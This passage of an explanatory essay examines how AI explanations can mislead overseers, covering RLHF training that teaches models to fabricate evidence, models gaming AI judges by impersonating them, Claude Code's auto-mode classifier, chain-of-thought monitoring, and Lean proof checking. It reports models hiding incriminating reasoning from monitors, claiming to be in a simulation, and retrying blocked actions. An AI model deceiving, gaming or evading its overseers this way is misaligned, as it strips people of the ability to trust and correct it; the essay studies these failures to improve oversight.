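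However, the false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was correlated with the number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The study can't show whether people reached false conclusions, since most political opinions are not simply true or false. But it suggests that an overseer should be wary of being impressed by a long list of specific facts.

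*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. The score therefore reflects only what people are likely to think is right, which is Christiano's informed oversight problem again. Training will favor fabricated quotations if people find them reassuring.

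In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether this happens. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one.

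The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
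|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were barely more accurate after training, if at all. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. Evaluators still made an effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, as they had before training, and spent slightly longer on the programs.

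Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case, it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also self-contradictory less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

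### A dispute about the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems with the reading task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. During training, the language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead.

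They reran the version with the general reward model, using complete passages, a newer language model and a prompt that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether their model would have misled people less. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

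*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage was realistic because people with little time can't check a long article either.

The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But a reward model that receives an argument without the passage is in much the same position as an overseer who approves explanations without looking at the actions. Together, the two experiments suggest that this kind of oversight teaches a model to argue, and that an overseer who also has the evidence can teach it to answer correctly.

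### Judges that have the whole problem

Having the evidence is not always enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The judge had the whole problem and the worked solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

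At first, training for approval improved the model's mathematics. Its accuracy rose from about two-thirds to a peak of 73%. It then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found easier ways to win. It adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and wrote comments as though it were the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. (Training the same model to act as a critic too, so that the judge read a criticism of each solution before deciding, largely prevented the decline.)

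A developer who couldn't check the answers would have seen only the reward rising and would not have known when to stop. Someone who asks for explanations because they can't judge the action is usually in the same position.

An AI can win approval simply by claiming to have done the work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an AI judge scored responses against a list of requirements. As training went on, responses increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without containing the required derivation or explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores. *OPD Before RL* addressed this by having the judge quote the passage that met each requirement and removing credit if there was none. Similarly, an agent's statement that it has "confirmed" that every branch is merged should get no credit unless the agent shows evidence of the check.

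A second judge may not catch misleading outputs that were optimized for the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to get high scores from AI judges that reasoned before scoring. The models learned to produce misleading outputs that included favorable assessments of themselves. These outputs also got high scores from stronger judges not used in training, and one of the small models ranked above far more capable models on a creative writing test.

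A stronger judge partly resisted a weak model's explanations in a study where the explanations weren't optimized to win approval. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), AI judges assessed answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, it accepted 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, accepted 29% without the reasoning and 8% with it.

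However, Claude also went from rejecting 9% of the right answers to rejecting 44%. Its d′, calculated from these rates, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, so it had become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge became more inclined to accept them. An overseer who has learned to spot one model's misleading explanations can't assume that the same skill will work on its successor.

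### Are honest cases easier to make?

One can reasonably argue that optimizing explanations for approval should favor the truth. An honest advocate can point to real evidence and give an account whose parts already fit together, while a dishonest one has to invent evidence and keep it consistent with whatever the reviewer already knows. If so, a model under pressure to convince reviewers might do so most easily by giving correct explanations.

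Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. They told a model to give wrong answers and then trained it for the judge's approval as before. It learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a model without the instruction. The researchers think solving the problems was at first an easier way to win than misleading the judge. But once the model solved most of the problems it could, exploiting the judge became the easier way to gain more reward.

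Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that in debate, where an opponent can respond, more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers.

How much being right helps an AI persuade a reviewer seems to depend on what the reviewer already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed tricky reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the right answer made the AI more persuasive only when people had been very confident to begin with. When nobody told people the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When people learned the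 correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%.

An honest case is easier to make than a dishonest one if the reviewer would notice the dishonesty. The same condition limited the damage in the best-of-four calculation, where the reviewer knew enough to reject some bad actions however well the agent described them.

### Selection without intent

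Selection can make an AI's explanations misleading even if the AI doesn't know the truth or mean to hide it. People often call such an AI deceptive, which suggests that it does both. A program that keeps the most convincing of four explanations will keep a false one whenever it is the most convincing, even if the model believed all four. Training does something similar on a larger scale by reinforcing whatever won approval. Wen and colleagues call their result "unintended," meaning that the developers did not intend it, and leave open what the model intended.

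In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. One model argued for conviction from a fixed list of evidence, another played a juror, and the only substantial reward was for moving the juror's belief. With a skeptical juror, the number of fabricated claims per case rose from about one to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical appeals also tended to go with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from misrepresentation.

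The researchers then showed the prosecuting model its own fabrications and asked whether they were true. It accepted some as genuine evidence, and accepted more when it was still playing the prosecutor. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same fabrications. At least some of the false claims were therefore probably mistakes that training had rewarded. Others look more deliberate, since models given a list of prohibited tactics sometimes acknowledged the prohibition in their reasoning and used the tactics anyway.

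The pressure to win approval can also come from outside the model that writes the explanations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score from an AI judge. The judge favored certain keywords, so the optimizer instructed the agent to begin every rationale with boilerplate full of them. Even a single ordinary justification can mislead. Cai and colleagues found that plain explanations swayed judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

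The distinction matters because a remedy for lying may not work on selection. A detector based on a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried the detector on their own model's errors, it did little better than chance. Wei and colleagues trained their model to recognize fabrications. It learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

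Penalizing the tactics worked better. It cut their number by more than half, but the models then became only modestly more persuasive, and the penalty reduced coercive language more than distortion of the facts. The same AI model played the juror and identified the tactics to penalize, so a fabrication it missed could still earn a reward. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning has the same problem, because it can produce reasoning that only looks acceptable. Developers could instead reward explanations for being easy to check.

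An estimate of how often bad actions get convincing explanations applies only to the system tested. Training can change that rate, and so can letting the agent submit the best of several attempts. The judge also needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to adjust it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples researchers had used to adjust it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

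## Should the reviewer judge the action without seeing the explanation?

An explanation can't mislead a reviewer who never sees it. Hiding it works best when the reviewer can judge the action from other evidence, and worst when only the agent knows what makes the action good or bad. Both situations arise in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second AI model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's commands.

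### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and changes to files outside the project. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags a command, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

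Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages, its descriptions of commands, or the commands' results. Anthropic hides the agent's words because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because a file or web page might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the results to what the classifier read made it worse at catching real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. Giving the classifier only the commands made it better at catching these cases, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. Because it added the agent's messages and the results together,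 it's unclear how much of the harm came from the agent's arguments.

### What the classifier blocks and misses

In March, Anthropic reported tests on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real overreaching actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
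| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

When calculated from these rates, d′ rises from 2.9 to 3.6 with the second stage, and c falls from 0.07 to −0.85. The extra reasoning makes the classifier better at telling good actions from bad, but also much more lenient. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misread what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't authorized a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the shared copy. The classifier never saw the agent's messages, so they can't have caused these mistakes. A reviewer can therefore wrongly excuse an action even without seeing the agent's explanation.

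Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm. The agent receives the classifier's reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. They stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and it approved only 6 that a tester blocked.

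The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding explanations, because the testers and the classifier differed in far more than what they read. It is better evidence for relieving tired people of reviewing than for hiding explanations from reviewers.

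Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single commands. People do object when they have something readable to consider. This doesn't show that they are good at spotting bad plans, because a user may reject a sensible plan to have the work done another way. The rejection rate for single commands may also be low because most of them are harmless.

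### What the reviewer can no longer see

Hiding the agent's words and results also hides true and useful facts. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job "abc123". The classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that job ID or made it up. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the agent checks whether a code repository is public, the classifier sees the command but not the answer.

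Some of these facts can come from a source the agent doesn't write. The classifier now receives a report of any unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context of this kind, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests that left it unclear what the agent should change, how widely, or at what risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent made many of its changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check.

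Among the actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its d′ was about zero. Ji and colleagues say that their requests differ too much from everyday work for this to contradict Anthropic's figures. But the result shows that a blind reviewer may have little information to judge by when the user has been vague.

The text of a command may also not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent runs the project's own cleanup routine. The same command deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another.

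Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's tool did hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then varied what their own AI reviewer could read. In some runs, the reviewer also received a report of what the command had done in an isolated environment that could be restored.

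| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing the full dialogue mostly made the reviewer stricter when the action's effects weren't shown. When they were shown, the reviewer did slightly better without the dialogue, but only by seven tasks. Also, the user never wanted the damage in these tasks. When a user might have asked for a deletion, the reviewer needs to see at least the request to know whether the deletion is acceptable.

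### Reading the reasoning for signs of bad intent

A reviewer has more reason to read what an AI writes when the AI did not write it to win approval. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring a model's chain of thought for intent to misbehave. Developers often reward a reasoning model for its final result and not for its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Some models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning while misbehaving.

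Korbak and colleagues add that models of the standard design need the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. At least some of the reasoning behind a complicated plan must therefore appear in the text, although the incriminating part might not.

There is evidence that reading the reasoning helps. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors caught more reward hacking by coding agents when the monitors could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small research models and found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the actions. In several examples, the model's final answer omitted an influence that its reasoning had stated.

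Anthropic regards the two kinds of review as complementary. Reviewing actions may catch a model that hides its intentions, while reviewing reasoning may catch one whose actions look harmless. An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 provides a small test of this. Anthropic's models had gained access to real outside systems during security exercises because of a configuration error. (These incidents are separate from the one at AISI.) Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents.

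In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. These claims persuaded a monitor that read its reasoning. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article by the technology company noze, reports that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. Auto mode's classifier, which never sees the reasoning, would have blocked 66%.

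Anthropic's investigators had also trusted the models too much. In July they reported that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

In the second incident, an internal research model's actions looked so much like an ordinary exercise that auto mode's classifier would have blocked only 7% of them, but the monitor that read the model's reasoning caught the incident. The classifier and the monitor both caught the third. Each kind of review missed one incident that the other caught, but three incidents are too few to say which is better.

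The reasoning may also become less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring it depends on five conditions:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text is faithful.
4. The monitor notices harmful behavior.
5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

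Recent models put several of these conditions in doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and more able to control what it writes there. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and says Astra is better behaved overall. Training may partly reverse the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training could make models' reasoning more useful to monitors, though it is not yet clear how well those gains survive further training.

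Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer learns much more from reasoning that states bad intent than from reasoning that doesn't.

### Counting explanations only against an action

One way to act on this difference is to let an explanation count against an action but never for it:

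1. A first reviewer judges the action without the explanation.
2. If the first reviewer blocks the action, it stays blocked.
3. If the first reviewer approves it, a second reviewer reads the explanation and may block the action after all.

Two reviewers are safer than one who promises to use explanations only as reasons to reject an action. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, warning judges that an explanation might bias them barely helped.

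Under this rule, no explanation can get an action approved if the first reviewer would block it. If the second reviewer is fully deceived, the result is the same as if nobody had read the explanation. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reassurances would not have lifted the first reviewer's blocks. In the research model's case, the second reviewer could have added the missing block if it had read the reasoning before each action, but Anthropic's monitor was built to read records afterwards.

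The earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, gives a rough idea of the downside. Without explanations, the hypothetical reviewer blocked 60% of the bad actions and 20% of the good ones. Suppose a second reviewer then blocks 30% of the remaining bad actions and 2% of the remaining good ones.

| How explanations count | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 | 180 |
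| For or against | 55 | 90 |
| Only against | 28 | 194 |

The rule stops 27 more bad actions than letting explanations count either way, but it also blocks 104 more good ones. That is worthwhile if approving a bad action is more than about four times as harmful as blocking a good one. If the agent became so persuasive that the second reviewer never objected, the rule would still let through only 40 of the 100 bad actions, while a reviewer who let explanations count in an action's favor could approve all of them.

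Reviewers who can't see the explanation will block some good actions that look wrong until someone explains them. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database called "customers", which is a copy it made an hour ago for a test. A reviewer who sees only the command will probably block it, even though the agent's explanation is true and would show that the deletion is safe.

The overseer can still approve some of these actions after getting the missing fact from another source. A log might record when the agent created the copy, and the first reviewer could use it to reconsider the action. The overseer can use the agent's explanation to decide where to look, as long as the approval depends on the log and not on the agent's word. In Claude Code, a user who did want a blocked action can say so in the next message and let the agent try again.

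If an explanation can only count against an action, the agent also has a reason to say as little as possible. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that simply telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. The second reviewer could refuse any action that comes without an explanation, but an agent could satisfy that requirement with a few bland sentences. These would then help the action get past the second reviewer, though they still could not overturn a block by the first.

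Training on the second reviewer's decisions could make the problem worse by teaching the agent to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behavior, a risk Davies and Bearman warn about. Developers could keep these decisions out of training, but that may not entirely remove the pressure to hide intentions. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use monitoring to find and fix faulty training tasks may gradually favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

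An agent can also adapt to the first reviewer by changing its commands. According to noze, when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with blocks in place, the model systematically tried variants of the blocked action. Hiding the agent's arguments doesn't stop this, so the overseer also has to limit retries.

The rule depends most of all on the first reviewer being able to judge the action, and nobody could judge the particle accelerator in Christiano's example. If the first reviewer approved designs they couldn't judge, to avoid losing the good ones, a bad design would be caught only if its explanation happened to reveal a flaw the second reviewer could recognize.

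## Which explanations can be checked instead of trusted?

An overseer who can't judge an action directly may still be able to check the argument for it. An argument is checkable if the overseer can test its claims without trusting the system that made them. The best examples come from mathematics and computing, where a machine can check the argument. The argument for an ordinary action usually includes some claims the overseer can check and some that nobody can.

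### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any choice of true or false for each letter makes this formula true:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

An AI answers that A is true, B is false and C is true. The overseer can put those values in and see that all three brackets hold: the first because A is true, the second because C is true, and the third because B is false. The check works whether the AI found the values by reasoning, guessing or copying them. A formula with 300 letters has more possible combinations of values than there are atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed combination takes one pass through the formula.

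A wrong combination always fails this check, no matter how many the AI submits or how well it argues for them. Fok and Weld had checks like this in mind when they compared a good explanation to a certificate. But if the AI says that no combination works, nobody knows how to give a similarly short proof of that for every formula.

### Programs that come with a proof

Proof-carrying code lets a computer check a justification for one kind of action, running a program. Necula and Lee (1996) applied the idea to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. A developer may want an application to run a small program inside the kernel, for example to pick out the network messages it needs, but faulty code there can corrupt everything else.

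The procedure has four steps:

1. The host, which is the system that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It might say that the program may read only the message it receives and write only to its own working memory.
2. The program's author supplies the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host works out from the program itself what has to be true for it to obey the policy, and checks that the proof establishes this.
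4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program.

The program's author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host only has to check it. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority, so it doesn't have to know who wrote the program.

The third step ties the proof to the program. If someone changes the program afterwards, the old proof either fails or shows that the new version is safe too. An agent's written explanation isn't tied to its command in this way, so the agent can write "delete merged branches" for a command that also deletes unmerged ones.

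The proof shows only that the program obeys the policy. Appel and Felten (2001) describe the early policy as a simple one that limited which parts of memory a program could read, write and execute. A program that threw away every network message would obey it. Appel and Felten also show how to specify many other policies.

### Checking by asking questions

Some claims have no known short proof, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power but may be lying.

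Suppose the prover claims that two airlines' route maps are different networks, meaning that no renaming of the airports on one map would turn it into the other. Each map has 1,000 airports, so the verifier can't try every renaming. Instead:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the maps.
2. It gives the airports on that map random new names and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which map it came from.
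4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim if the prover is right every time.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one it received. If they are the same, the renamed network could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The procedure therefore has the two properties that define an interactive proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness, in a narrower sense than when we call a justification sound). Soundness in this sense holds however dishonest or clever the prover is, as long as the prover can't see the coin tosses.

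Repeated attempts weaken this evidence too, but the verifier can make up for it. A dishonest prover that could start again 1,000 times would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at least once. Ten more questions per attempt would bring that back to about one in a million. An overseer who reads persuasive paragraphs has no similar way to restore the strength of the evidence. (Debate is a related procedure in which a second AI argues the other side.)

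### Proofs by authors nobody has to trust

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that this lets people believe a proof that a model wrote without supervision, because they have to trust the kernel but not the model's reasoning.

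In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the famous Riemann Hypothesis. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so mathematicians still have to extract its strategy. They can accept the theorem before anyone can explain why it is true. Christiano's overseers had to reject the particle accelerator or trust an argument they couldn't follow. A formal proof lets people check an argument without following it, but only for a claim that someone can state exactly.

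The checker can be wrong too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled code gave the whole original string. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean marked the result as checked. The bug was outside the kernel, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that this proof also relied on the compiler. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exploited a bug in the kernel itself, which Lean's developers fixed within about an hour.

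Such bugs are rare, and careful users take precautions against them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) test AI models on 68 open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. They assume that a model may try to cheat, so a separate program reruns each proof through the kernel, allows only Lean's three standard assumptions, and checks that the theorem exactly matches their own copy.

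### Someone still has to read the theorem

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that Lean's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements." A reader can skip the proof but still has to read the statement it proves. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, show how much this can matter. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time.

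In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force can stop flowing smoothly. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The result settles the official prize problem, which includes versions with a force, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one.

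Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the version without a force in November, with heavy use of AI. Their fluid has to be moving at the start, because without a force a fluid at rest stays at rest. Someone who saw in September that Lean had accepted a "Navier–Stokes proof", but didn't read the theorem, might have believed that the version without a force was already proved.

The force was plainly visible in OpenAI's announcement. In other cases, the formal statement was not what its writers intended. The mathematician John Baez reports that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in the problem's Lean statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a theorem about a class of mathematical objects that, as written, contained only the zero function. The theorem was true but established almost nothing. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer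 later noticed the problem.

Aristotle also produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, later concluded that it had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

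Sometimes the original question is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom mention problem 741, a conjecture about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that the set contains. Mathematicians define density in several ways. An AI disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

These mistakes may be common when AI systems work on many problems at once. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), experts graded 200 of an AI's answers to Erdős problems. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The answers were in ordinary language, not Lean, and the AI often misread terms because nobody had told it which definitions the problem collection used.

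### How much is left to read?

Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof, but it can require a rare kind of expertise. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August. The statements a person would have to read made up 0.263% of the code, but they relied on 218 definitions written for the release rather than taken from Lean's shared library, which many people have examined.

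One of the ten results is a proposed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but a dispute over whether the proof's construction met the conjecture's conditions was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi think checking the statement would take several days of work by a specialist who is also fluent in Lean. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by an AI agent.

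Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could ever check that a formal statement matches an informal question, because someone would first have to write the question formally and then know whether that version was right. This shows that a formal proof can't settle whether the two match, but it doesn't show that only a person can. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest letting people or AI agents make the comparison and rechecking a random sample to see how often each gets it wrong. However, an overseer who has an AI make the comparison is trusting that AI's judgment, even if no one has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

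It is safer for the overseer to write or approve the statement before the AI starts work, as Adamczewski and Bloom do, because the AI then can't get credit for proving an easier one.

### The explanation may not be what the computer checked

A Lean proof often comes with a paper that explains the argument to people, but Lean checks only the proof, so the paper's argument can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

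Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the paper requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They argue that Lean's check shows the theorem is true but doesn't show that the paper's argument for it works, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

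An overseer can run a test to confirm that an agent's deletion is safe, but the test doesn't confirm the agent's explanation for the deletion. If the overseer plans to rely on that explanation elsewhere, for instance to predict what the agent will delete next month, they have to check it separately.

A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. OpenAI says that it began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that it later realized the rumors were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The two had been working on related equations with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work.

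OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was released. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI also says an investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent.

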